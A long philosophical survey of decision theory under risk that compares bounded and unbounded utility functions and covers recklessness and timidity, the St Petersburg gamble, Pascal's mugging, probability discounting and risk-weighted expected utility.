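Wilkinson's "Indology Objection" targets theories that keep Background Independence but reject recklessness. Suppose the safe option gives v for certain, the risky one gives V with a tiny probability, and such a theory ranks the risky option no higher than the safe one, however large V is. Wilkinson then adds uncertainty about the total value of life in the Indus Valley civilisation, a Bronze Age society about which much remains unknown. He models this uncertainty with a Cauchy distribution, which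 is bell-shaped but has far fatter tails than a normal distribution.

The safe option raises the world's total value to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short of that level by v or less, which is very unlikely if the spread of possible totals is wide enough. The risky option, if it succeeds, raises the total to that level even from far below. If V is large enough, the risky option gives a better chance of reaching each level. It is then better by *Stochastic Dominance*, a principle that even most critics of expected utility theory accept.

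But suppose that years of excavation would reveal exactly how much value the civilisation contained. Whatever the figure, Background Independence implies that the risky option is no better than the safe one. Before the excavation, the theory's adherents must judge the risky option better, even though they know they would withdraw this judgement whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this even more absurd than letting the judgement depend on the facts about Egypt.

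The agent with u(x) = x/(x+100) avoids this second problem, the Indology Objection, by accepting the Egyptology Objection in full. It may take the gamble while it is uncertain about the past, but only because the gamble is better for some of the past totals it might discover. In the choice between ten sure units and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000, the sure thing is better if the past total is below 1,000, and the gamble is better if it is above 1,000. The agent has a reason to do the research because the result could lead it to choose either option.

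Russell describes two kinds of bounded function that satisfy Background Independence. In the first, n happy lives have a utility of −2^−n, which rises towards 0 as n grows. Adding ten happy lives elsewhere multiplies the expected utility of every option by 2^−10, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the function continues in the same way for bad lives, each further bad life doubles the loss, so utility has no lower limit and the agent is negatively reckless. Russell proves more generally that, given Background Independence, Stochastic Dominance and some further assumptions, including a weak version of the independence axiom, a theory must be reckless about gains or about losses.

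The second kind of function gives up one of those further assumptions, that enough good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. It uses separate bounded functions for nearby and distant goods and adds the results. Egypt then has no effect on local choices. But suppose both functions are x/(x+100), with 10,000 units of good far away and one nearby. More distant goods can add less than 1/101 to utility, while losing the nearby unit subtracts 1/101. So no number of extra lives in the distant galaxy could make up for the loss of the one nearby.

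### Do the objections defeat themselves?

Russell's main reply challenges the principles that make these objections persuasive. The argument from distant galaxies seems to rest on *Separability*, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two nearby ones never changes which is better, even when the distant prospect is uncertain. Russell builds on a result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane to show that Separability contradicts Stochastic Dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

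Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Prospect W gives 2 lives if this happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Prospects X and Y also depend on a bonus coin.

| | Bonus coin heads; first heads on flip 1, 2, 3, … | Bonus coin tails; first heads on flip 1, 2, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
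| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

X gives 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. W gives 2, 4, 8 and so on with the same probabilities, so W is better than X and, by the same reasoning, better than Y. Suppose there is one copy of W nearby and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, replacing one copy with X and then the other with Y makes things worse each time, so two copies of W should be better than X and Y together. But as the last row shows, X and Y together give exactly twice what W gives, however the coins land.

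So if numbers are all that matter and Stochastic Dominance holds, what happens in a distant galaxy sometimes affects which local prospect is better, on reckless and timid theories alike. Beckstead and Thomas had already said that modest violations of Separability might be acceptable and that they objected only to dramatic ones. Russell agrees that a version of Separability restricted to prospects with finitely many outcomes is consistent and supports recklessness, but he doubts that anyone has a reason to believe it that isn't also a reason to believe the general version. His reply weakens the argument from principle. The choice between the two programmes is harder to explain away, because it involves only three possibilities and looks just as strange without a general principle behind it.

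Russell has a stronger reply to the Indology Objection. Wilkinson's complaint relies on what Russell calls *Negative Reflection*, the principle that if one prospect would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is no better now. Reckless theories violate this principle too. In a version that Kosonen gives, one game yields 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of flips a coin takes to land heads, and a second game yields 2^n + 1, with n set by a separate coin. The second game is better by Stochastic Dominance. But a reckless theory ranks the first game above any finite number of lives, so once we learn how many lives the second game has yielded, it will be no better than the first, whatever the result. Negative Reflection then implies that the second game is no better now, which contradicts Stochastic Dominance.

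Wilkinson's opponents can therefore accuse his side of inconsistency in return. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a bounded function satisfies both Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection, but no reckless theory can satisfy both. Russell finds every consistent view in this area very strange, including the bounded ones, and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them, so he does not conclude that recklessness is false.

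### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen's own argument concerns bounded agents that act for other people. *Total utilitarianism* is the view that one population is better than another exactly when it contains more well-being in total. Since the total has no upper limit, someone who accepts this view and also wants bounded utility must convert totals into utilities with a function that flattens out. Kosonen proves that the combination violates *Ex Ante Pareto*, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. ("Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how things will turn out.)

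An agent with bounded utility can choose a policy that is worse for everyone affected. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets 100 units of well-being, and the other gets nothing. Under a second, both get 110 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Each person has an even chance of 100 under the first policy and of 110 under the second, so the second is better for both, whether or not they like taking risks. But suppose the agent's utility is u(x) = x/(x+100), where x is total well-being. The first policy guarantees a total of 100, which has a utility of 0.5. The second gives an even chance of 220 or nothing, which has an expected utility of about 0.34. The agent therefore chooses the first policy, although it is worse for both Ann and Bob.

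Utilitarians have particular reason to object to violations of Ex Ante Pareto, because they often appeal to it in arguing against rival views, such as those that give priority to the worse off. Kosonen concedes that ignoring tiny probabilities, the main alternative to bounding utility, also violates the principle. We therefore can't use it to choose between these two ways of avoiding recklessness.

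One might instead question Ex Ante Pareto. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out, so the principle gives inconsistent results unless we limit which descriptions are acceptable. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* extends the point to almost all choices of policy. In the example, we could describe the two people as "the one the coin favours" and "the other one" instead of as Ann and Bob. The favoured person gets 100 for certain under the first policy and an even chance of 110 under the second. Under this description, the second policy is no longer better for everyone, so Ex Ante Pareto does not apply. A defender of the principle can insist on proper names, but must then explain why the principle should use names rather than other descriptions.

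One can also defend the agent's choice directly. Under the second policy, there is an even chance that nobody gets anything. Someone who cares above all that the world as a whole does not go badly may want to exclude that possibility, even if doing so makes each person's prospects somewhat worse. This defence requires giving up Ex Ante Pareto, and it is plausible only if avoiding the worst total matters apart from its effect on Ann and Bob.

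### Preferences and objective value

Wilkinson's objections assume that units of value are units of what really matters. He grants that the first apple or dollar can reasonably be worth more than the hundredth, but he thinks it is incoherent to say this of moral value itself, because one more unit of value is by definition an improvement of one unit. That reasoning does not apply to an agent whose utility function only represents its preferences. Such an agent can be risk-averse without being inconsistent. It can agree that saving a billion lives is a thousand times as good as saving a million, and still prefer saving a million for certain to a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion.

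The agent's own preferences can still be grounds for an objection. If it considers the raffle and finds that it does want the seventh change, then the function x/(x+100) does not correctly record its preferences. This objection is more serious for some goods than for others. A person with a comfortable fortune might refuse a 1 per cent risk of destitution for any sum, and see nothing to correct. But few people who wanted to save lives would let a billion others die so that an unlikely accident would leave 994 survivors rather than 993.

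Kosonen's argument also applies only to some agents. Ex Ante Pareto is a principle about what is better overall, so an agent that cares only about its own garden has no reason to satisfy it. An agent that wants to do what is best for other people does have a reason, because if it violated the principle, it would impose a policy that each of them has grounds to reject.

Whether distant facts matter also depends on what the agent cares about. If its utility depends only on the good it does itself, ancient Egypt is irrelevant. Beckstead and Thomas reject this as an account of how good the world is, because they think the value of an excellent life does not diminish with distance. It may still accurately describe someone's preferences, but that agent's choices would then depend on its own past. For example, a doctor might have the utility function u(x) = x/(x+100), where x is the number of lives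 she has saved. At the start of her career, she would save ten people for certain rather than take a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000. After saving 10,000 people, she would take the chance.

The doctor knows what she has already done, but an agent that cares about good wherever it occurs could know its utility function completely and still not know whether to gamble, because the right choice depends on how much good the rest of the universe contains.

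## What must an agent with unbounded utility accept?

An agent with unbounded utility is reckless, but it satisfies all four axioms as long as every prospect has finitely many possible outcomes. Its expected utilities are then finite numbers, and ranking prospects by them never leads to a contradiction. Contradictions can arise when a gamble has infinitely many possible prizes.

### The St Petersburg gamble

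Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 units of utility if this happens on the first flip, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and 2ⁿ on the nth. The nth prize has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so each prize adds exactly 1 to the expected utility:

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows past every finite number, so the gamble has no finite expected utility.

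The name comes from the Proceedings of the St Petersburg Academy, where Daniel Bernoulli published the problem in 1738, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. His prizes were sums of money, and he solved the problem by replacing money with utility. If a prize's utility is the base-2 logarithm of its value in ducats, the nth prize has a utility of n, the expected utility is 2, and the gamble is worth only 4 ducats. But with prizes of 2^(2ⁿ) ducats, the nth prize again has a utility of 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite. If utility has no upper limit, someone can always design prizes that make the expected utility infinite, a point Beckstead and Thomas trace back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

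*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) argues that the gamble is better than every finite amount without using an infinite sum, so the argument works even if the expected utility formula doesn't apply to such sums. A shortened gamble that pays nothing if the coin hasn't landed heads within n flips has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of n. The full gamble pays at least as much however the coin lands, and sometimes more, so it is better than a guaranteed n units. Since n can be any number, the full gamble is better than every finite amount. The agent would give up a guaranteed million units to play, although the gamble pays 4 units or less three times out of four and has only one chance in 524,288 of paying a million or more.

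The gamble isn't worth an infinite amount either. It always pays a finite prize, so anything better than every finite prize would also be better than the gamble. Russell and Isaacs conclude that the gamble has no fair price. Any sure thing the agent could trade for it would be worth too little or too much.

### From the axioms to bounded utility

This agent violates continuity once the axioms cover gambles of this kind. Suppose the best prospect is the St Petersburg gamble, the middle one is 2 units for certain, and the worst is nothing. Continuity requires some probability p at which a chance p of playing the gamble is exactly as good as 2 sure units. If the gamble is cut off after three trillion flips, its expected utility is three trillion, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing it is worth 3 units. The full gamble is better still, so the same chance of playing it is better than 2 sure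 units. This holds for any positive probability, because we can always allow enough flips. At a probability of zero the agent gets nothing, which is worse than 2 units, so no probability makes the two equally good.

Kenneth Arrow noted this conflict in 1965, and it supports an argument for bounded utility. If rational preferences satisfy continuity for all prospects, and unbounded utility makes a St Petersburg gamble possible, then a rational agent's utility must be bounded. Savage reached the same conclusion from another of his axioms, which requires a prospect's value to lie between the values of its best and worst possible outcomes. A St Petersburg gamble violates this axiom because it is better than every one of its possible outcomes. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, counts Savage among those who accept an upper limit on utility for this kind of reason.

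Another way to protect the axioms is to deny that anyone could face the gamble. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey argued that whoever offers it is lying, because no one has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the agent only has to think the larger prizes have some chance of being real, and that this chance doesn't shrink too quickly as the prizes grow. If it believes the bank will pay the nth prize with probability 1/n, the expected utility is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. If the probability is 1/n², the sum converges to about 1.64. Whether the agent faces a St Petersburg gamble therefore depends on how fast its confidence falls, and Jeffrey gives no reason to think it falls fast enough to keep the expected utility finite.

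Martin Smith and Frank Hong try to exclude the gamble by changing the probabilities. On their view, whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and an agent always knows some limit on what its options could yield. For example, it might know that a fair coin will not land tails 100 times in a row, so that result has probability zero instead of 1 in 2^100. Goodsell rejects both claims. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the coin being fair, since every sequence of 100 flips is then equally unlikely, and one of them must occur.

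The argument for bounded utility relies on continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson found only "almost a money-pump argument". Russell and Isaacs think that theorists adopted continuity mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. A defender of unbounded utility could give it up for infinite gambles and keep the other three axioms. But another objection to unbounded utility doesn't rely on continuity.

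### Two copies of the same gamble

Suppose A and B are St Petersburg gambles that depend on separate coins. B will pay a finite prize, and whatever that prize is, the agent would rather play A than have it. This seems to make A better than B. But the same reasoning makes B better than A, and they can't each be better than the other. They should be equally good, since they offer the same prizes with the same odds.

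The reasoning relies on what Beckstead and Thomas call *prospect-outcome dominance*, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. An agent with unbounded utility has to reject this principle. Even one copy of the gamble is enough for a counterexample, because the gamble is better than each of its own outcomes but not better than itself.

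Rejecting the principle can cost the agent money. Russell and Isaacs describe Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last. She owns ticket A, and a stranger across town offers her ticket B plus $100 for it. The ride costs $50, so the swap would leave her with an equally good ticket and $50 more, and she goes. At the door she learns that B's coin landed heads on the fourth flip, so B pays $16. She would now rather keep A than have $116, so she goes home without swapping. She would have done this whatever B had paid, so she always ends up with A and $50 less.

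Lin could have foreseen this, since she knows her own preferences. But in a variant of the story, she loses money even with foresight. The stranger will visit Lin, tell her what ticket A pays, and then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She can pay $50 to cancel the visit. Lin knows that once she hears what A pays, she will want to swap, because B is better than any finite prize. For now, she would rather have A and lose $50 than have B and lose $100. So she pays $50 to avoid free information, although she could have listened and kept her ticket. Because she knows her utility function completely, she can predict her mistake, but she can find no cheaper way to prevent it.

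Lin might resolve in advance to keep her ticket whatever she hears. Russell and Isaacs consider this "giving up", because she would be following decision theory when she makes the plan and ignoring it afterwards. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that in similar situations each choice is reasonable when the person makes it, and that she loses only because she can't control her later self. But this defence would also excuse people who lose money in ordinary cases by violating the independence axiom. Anyone who uses it to protect unbounded utility can no longer use one of the main arguments for expected utility theory.

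Russell and Isaacs attribute Lin's trouble to violating the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Suppose we divide the future into separate possibilities, perhaps infinitely many. If B is at least as good as A given each possibility, the principle requires B to be at least as good as A overall, and strictly better if it is strictly better given at least one possibility with positive probability. Savage accepted this for a finite number of possibilities. Lin can't satisfy the infinite version, because she prefers A given every result of B's coin and B given every result of A's. Russell and Isaacs see no good reason to limit the principle to finite cases, since the usual arguments against regret and against paying to avoid information apply equally well when a question has infinitely many possible answers.

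### The problem without expected utility theory

The agent cannot avoid this problem by adopting a different decision rule if it remains reckless. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble assuming only that the agent is reckless, without assigning any utilities.

1. Start with any payoff x₀. By recklessness, there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain.
2. There is also a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, a payoff x₃ such that a 1/8 chance of x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on.
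3. Now consider a gamble that gives x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, x₃ with probability 1/8, and so on through the whole list.
4. This gamble is at least as good as a 1/8 chance of x₃ with nothing otherwise, because it never pays less. So it is better than x₂ for certain. The same reasoning shows that it is better than every other payoff on the list.

The gamble is therefore better than each of its outcomes, which violates prospect-outcome dominance. Apart from recklessness and transitivity, the argument assumes only *outcome-outcome dominance*, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A reckless theory that keeps transitivity must reject one of these two dominance principles. Beckstead and Thomas find both compelling and consider the conflict a serious objection to recklessness, since the timid theories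 they examine can satisfy both.

### Infinite goods

So far every prize has been finite. Suppose there is also some chance of an infinite good, such as a happy life that never ends. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good for certain. They call this *infinity obsession*. It follows because, for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, a reckless agent prefers that probability of some larger finite good. An infinite good is better than the larger finite one, so the agent also prefers the same probability of the infinite good to the sure one.

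Infinity obsession goes further than recklessness. A reckless agent will turn down a given finite prize if the odds of getting it are poor enough, but an infinity-obsessed agent won't turn down an infinite prize unless the chance of getting it is exactly zero. With a slightly stronger dominance principle, Beckstead and Thomas also show that the agent will accept any finite sacrifice to make an infinite good even slightly more likely. It would rather have a one-in-a-million chance of the infinite good and nothing otherwise than a one-in-1,000,001 chance of it and a finite utopia otherwise.

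An ordinary unbounded utility function also can't rank an infinite good of this kind above every finite good, because whatever number we assigned to it, some finite good would have a higher one. An agent whose unbounded utility function covers every outcome must either deny that any outcome is better than all finite goods or use something other than real numbers as utilities. A bounded function can rank endless life above every finite life. With u(x) = x/(x+100), where x is years of life, endless life can have a utility of 1, and the agent would still prefer a hundred sure years to a 49 per cent chance of living forever.

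Infinity obsession might change little about how an agent acts. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping future civilisations survive and flourish could be the best way to promote both finite and infinite goods. But the agent's reasons would change. The main reason to avoid smoking would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to provide infinite value, and the pain of lung cancer would hardly matter.

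The "infinite research" example shows what could happen when the two aims diverge. In it, our distant descendants are almost certain that infinite goods are impossible, and they are right. They can use their resources to build an excellent finite society or to keep looking for an infinite good. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure makes them more certain that it is hopeless, but they continue as long as any doubt remains. Their recklessness leads to single-mindedness, even though they also value the society they could have built.

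### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3 cubed, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty, but an agent whose utility falls in proportion to the number of deaths would need to be extraordinarily certain of this to refuse.

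Nick Bostrom's 2009 version uses smaller numbers and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do this. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which is worth more to Pascal than the contents of his wallet, so he hands the wallet over.

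Bounded utility solves Pascal's problem. If x happy days have a utility of x/(x+100), a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of any number of happy days has an expected utility of at most 10^−16, which is less than the utility of a single happy second. Another solution is to ignore such small probabilities. Someone who keeps unbounded utility and counts every probability has to find fault with Pascal's estimate or accept his choice.

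Perhaps larger promises are less credible. If the chance that the mugger will provide N days is never more than 1/N, his offer is never worth more than one day. Robin Hanson proposed a reason for such a penalty when other people's lives are at stake. Only about one person in N can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so anyone should doubt very much that they are that person. This reasoning doesn't obviously apply to a promise of extra days for Pascal himself. The penalty also makes the agent nearly impossible to persuade. Even if the mugger split the sky open on request, the evidence would be far too weak to overcome a penalty of one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

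Yudkowsky's original worry was that, without such a penalty, the promised payoff can easily grow faster than its probability shrinks. One common rule halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. But "3↑↑↑↑3" is a very short description, and even a hundred more digits would lower the probability only by a factor of about 10^30, which is trivial next to the number of people at stake.

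One can also object that the mugger, or some other being, might instead reward people who refuse. If this were exactly as likely as the mugger's story, the two possibilities would cancel out and Pascal could keep his wallet. But he would need a reason to think the probabilities match exactly, since even a tiny difference, multiplied by such a large stake, would outweigh the wallet. This reply may change what Pascal should do, but his choice would still depend on comparing absurdly unlikely stories.

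Accepting that Pascal should pay is less outrageous if we distrust our intuitions about huge numbers. Russell and Isaacs mention an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. If people overlook a tenfold difference in birds, their reaction to a quadrillion happy days may be unreliable. Beckstead and Thomas add that people who imagine such offers worry that they are being tricked or are hallucinating. Reckless choices might look reasonable if the odds really were as stipulated. These considerations weaken the intuition against paying, but they don't show that Pascal should pay.

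### Are these only puzzles about infinity?

Defenders of unbounded utility can point out that infinity causes problems for everyone. Goodsell expects any developed theory of unbounded utility to have some counterintuitive consequences for this reason. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, thinks it rash to change what we value in finite cases because infinite ones are hard to calculate. On this view, the St Petersburg gamble shows that some axiom fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, not that saving a billion more lives matters less than it seems to. This defence is credible only if we can say which axiom fails and what remains without it.

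Ord evaluates the gamble with *hyperreal numbers*, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. For example, 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. To find a gamble's expected utility, Ord goes through the possible utilities in order and keeps a running total of each one multiplied by its probability. For the St Petersburg gamble, the total is 0 at utility 1, 1 at utility 2, 2 at utility 4, and 3 at utility 8. At utility n, it is log₂ n, rounded down. The gamble's expected utility is therefore log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω.

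These numbers let the agent make comparisons that it couldn't make with a single symbol for infinity. A half chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much as playing it, whereas half of ∞ is still ∞. But the result depends on the order of addition. If we add up the gamble flip by flip, each flip contributes 1 and the total is ω. Doubling every prize, to 4, 8, 16 and so on, also doesn't exactly double the gamble's value, because the running total comes to two units less than twice the original. Ord acknowledges that his method doesn't handle doubling cleanly and suggests adding up the gamble by going through the probabilities from 0 to 1 instead.

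Ord's approach requires the agent to give up continuity, or restate it to allow infinitely small probabilities. The agent must also give up the principle that no prospect is worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. It might therefore trade a guaranteed good worth log₂ ω for a St Petersburg ticket, knowing that it will receive a finite prize and regret the trade. Ord accepts this drawback. The agent can use hyperreal values to work out how much the gamble is worth, but they don't help Lin.

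Goodsell also keeps unbounded utility, and tries to preserve as much of the orthodox theory as possible. His *Decision theory unbound* (2024) aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. He retains expected utility for prospects with finitely many outcomes and stays neutral on whether it applies to all others. He must reject Savage's requirement that a prospect's value lie between the values of its outcomes, along with the Countable Sure Thing Principle, but he can keep Independence in its usual, finite form. Continuity can hold among finite prospects, but the one-in-a-trillion chance of the gamble shows that it can't hold for all prospects.

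Russell and Isaacs make the opposite choice. They keep the Countable Sure Thing Principle and conclude that something is wrong with Lin's preferences. They give up the continuity axiom instead, so they allow some goods to be infinitely better than others. In their example, Maggie would rather take any chance of going to the aquarium, even if she otherwise stays home, than go to the park for certain. Two bounded numbers represent each of her prospects, one for the chance of the aquarium and one for the chance of the park, and she considers the park only to break ties. Russell and Isaacs do prohibit an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, because anyone who had such a series could build a St Petersburg gamble from it. In their view, Lin's trouble therefore comes from finite value that keeps growing, not from infinite value.

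Maggie isn't reckless in the strict sense, since her goods don't come in ever larger finite amounts, but she would give up the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium. Without continuity, an agent can chase long shots even if each kind of value is bounded.

Russell and Isaacs are not sure their own principle is right. They discuss a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life was long enough. This preference seems perfectly coherent, yet it is enough to construct a gamble like Lin's. They also quote Vann McGee's objection that bounded utility would require people to give up a thousand years of bliss, if it started far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today, a preference they too find strange.

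Under all of these theories, an agent with unbounded utility still faces Pascal's choice. The gamble has only two possible outcomes, both finite, so it raises no problem about infinite sums and violates none of the four axioms. Ord recognises that his theory is fanatical about infinite goods and that Bostrom's case raises a similar difficulty with finite ones. His best guess is that the answer is a limit on what morality can demand, which would sometimes allow people to choose an option that is not the best. That might excuse Pascal for keeping his wallet, but it would not help an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

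## Can a different decision rule avoid recklessness?

Pascal hands over his wallet because he multiplies an enormous value by a tiny probability and acts on the result. Someone could agree with him about how good a quadrillion happy days would be and still object to the multiplication. Several philosophers take this view, letting value grow without limit but changing how an agent should respond to risk. An agent that avoids recklessness this way must still be timid or have non-transitive preferences, but a new rule might give it a better reason to be timid than a bound on utility does.

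### Treating small probabilities as zero

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should neglect cases with a very small probability. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes make choices that needlessly give them a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. He concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities at stake.

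Proposed thresholds vary widely. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) lists Buffon's of 1 in 10,000, Condorcet's of 1 in 144,768 and Monton's of 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under Monton's threshold, Pascal keeps his wallet, because he thinks the chance that the mugger will pay is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. Under Buffon's, the St Petersburg gamble is worth 13 units, because the 14th prize and all later ones have probabilities below 1 in 10,000.

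The simple version of this rule gives different verdicts depending on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years. If "ten happy years" is a single outcome, it has a probability of one half and the agent should count it. But ten years can go well in many slightly different ways. If there are 20,000 equally likely ways, each has a probability of 1 in 40,000. The agent then treats every one as impossible and sees no value in the offer. The agent can't solve this by describing outcomes more coarsely, because an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about.

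Beckstead and Thomas consider this flaw fatal and offer a replacement, *tail discounting*, which ignores unusually extreme payoffs instead of improbable ones. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the agent sets aside any payoff if the chance of getting one at least that good is below 1 in 10,000. It treats unusually bad payoffs the same way, then maximises expected value over the rest, using the extremes only to break ties. Splitting now makes almost no difference, because if the 20,000 versions of the ten happy years differ slightly in value, the agent sets aside only the best three.

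### Cibinel's dilemma

Tail discounting works when the agent compares a sure thing with a simple gamble, but it can fail when the enormous payoff might happen whichever option the agent chooses. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those of the orthodox theory or to cyclic preferences. Barrett gives numerical examples of both problems.

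Suppose an agent can give money to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives, or to speculative research with a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. Under tail discounting, the agent chooses the charity, because the research's payoff is unlikely enough to fall in the tail. But suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the future will contain 10^27 happy lives whatever the agent does. The research raises this chance from 0.01 to 0.01 + 10^−18. A 1 per cent chance is too large for the payoff to fall in the tail, so the agent counts the whole increase. The increase is worth 10^−18 × 10^27 lives, or a billion, so the agent funds the research, just as it would if it maximised expected value.

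The agent could instead consider only the difference it makes. It would take as a baseline what will happen whatever it chooses, and ignore tiny probabilities of changing that baseline by a huge amount. Barrett calls this *difference-making discounting*. The research has only a 10^−18 chance of making a difference, so the agent supports the charity whether or not a wonderful future might happen anyway.

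But this agent can end up paying to go round in a circle. Barrett describes three options.

| Option | Chance of $1,000,000 | Sure bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 100% | none |
| Medium | 95% | $50 |
| Hot | 90% | $100 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent ignores any chance of 5 per cent or less and values every dollar equally. It starts with Cold. Swapping to Medium brings a sure $50 and a 5 per cent chance of losing the million, which the agent ignores, so it pays a small fee to swap. Medium is now its baseline, and it pays another fee to swap to Hot for the same reason. Going from Hot back to Cold costs the $100 bonus but raises the chance of the million by ten percentage points, which is too large for the agent to ignore, so it pays a third fee to return to Cold.

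A lower threshold doesn't remove the circle. If the agent ignores only chances of 1 per cent or less, it makes the same three swaps when the options offer the million with chances of 100, 99 and 98 per cent. According to Cibinel, letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help either. He thinks that without a general framework for discounting, we must either accept the costs of fanaticism or question whether a normative theory of decision is viable at all.

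### Weighting probabilities by risk

An agent can also be cautious without ignoring any probability. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, the agent ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and starts with the utility of the worst. It then adds each improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might instead use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the better outcomes.

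Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² values every life equally and can either save ten people for certain or take a 1 per cent chance of saving more. If it maximised expected value, it would take the chance when more than 1,000 people could be saved. With risk weighting, the 1 per cent chance has a weight of only 0.0001, so the agent would require more than 100,000. If the chance were one in a trillion, the agent would require more than 10^25 with risk weighting, compared with 10^13 if it maximised expected value.

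The agent is much harder to tempt, but it is still reckless. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a gamble that pays y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, has a risk-weighted utility of r(p) × u(y). Since r(p) is above zero whenever p is, a large enough payoff can make this product as large as we like. The agent also accepts all 50,000 of the devil's trades if each year adds the same utility, because each trade multiplies the risk-weighted utility of its ticket by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98.

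Making the agent more cautious leads to absurd choices and still doesn't prevent recklessness. To refuse the devil's first trade, the agent would have to raise probabilities to the power of at least 2,302. It would then prefer one certain year of life to an even chance of 10^692 years. Whatever fixed power the agent used, a more generous devil could still offer a prize large enough to make it accept a reckless trade.

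The agent also gives up the independence axiom. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to the size of the prize, the agent prefers one sure unit to an even chance of three units, which is worth only 0.25 × 3, or 0.75. Now suppose the agent will get three units if a coin lands heads and its chosen option if it lands tails. Choosing the sure unit guarantees one unit and gives an even chance of two more, which is worth 1 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5. Choosing the gamble gives a 75 per cent chance of three units, which is worth 0.5625 × 3, or about 1.69. The agent therefore plans to gamble, but if the coin lands tails and it can choose again, it will prefer the sure unit.

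Setting r(p) to zero for small probabilities prevents recklessness, but it amounts to tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas show is itself an extreme form of risk weighting, with r(p) infinitely close to zero for small probabilities. So the agent avoids recklessness only by adopting a rule that Cibinel's dilemma already covers. Bounding utility would also prevent recklessness, but the bound would be hard to defend as an attitude to risk, since r already represents that attitude. It would look more like a claim that value has a limit.

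### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Perhaps rationality leaves some choices between risky options open. One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes that an agent must reject dominated options but may otherwise choose as it likes.

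This rule seems far too permissive. Suppose an agent can either save ten people for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of saving a billion. Neither option dominates, because the first gives a better chance of saving at least ten people and the second gives a better chance of saving more. Tarsney replies that an agent that cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain how much value there is apart from what its choice affects. Dominance then depends on the chance of reaching each overall total, and this *background uncertainty* can make one option dominate.

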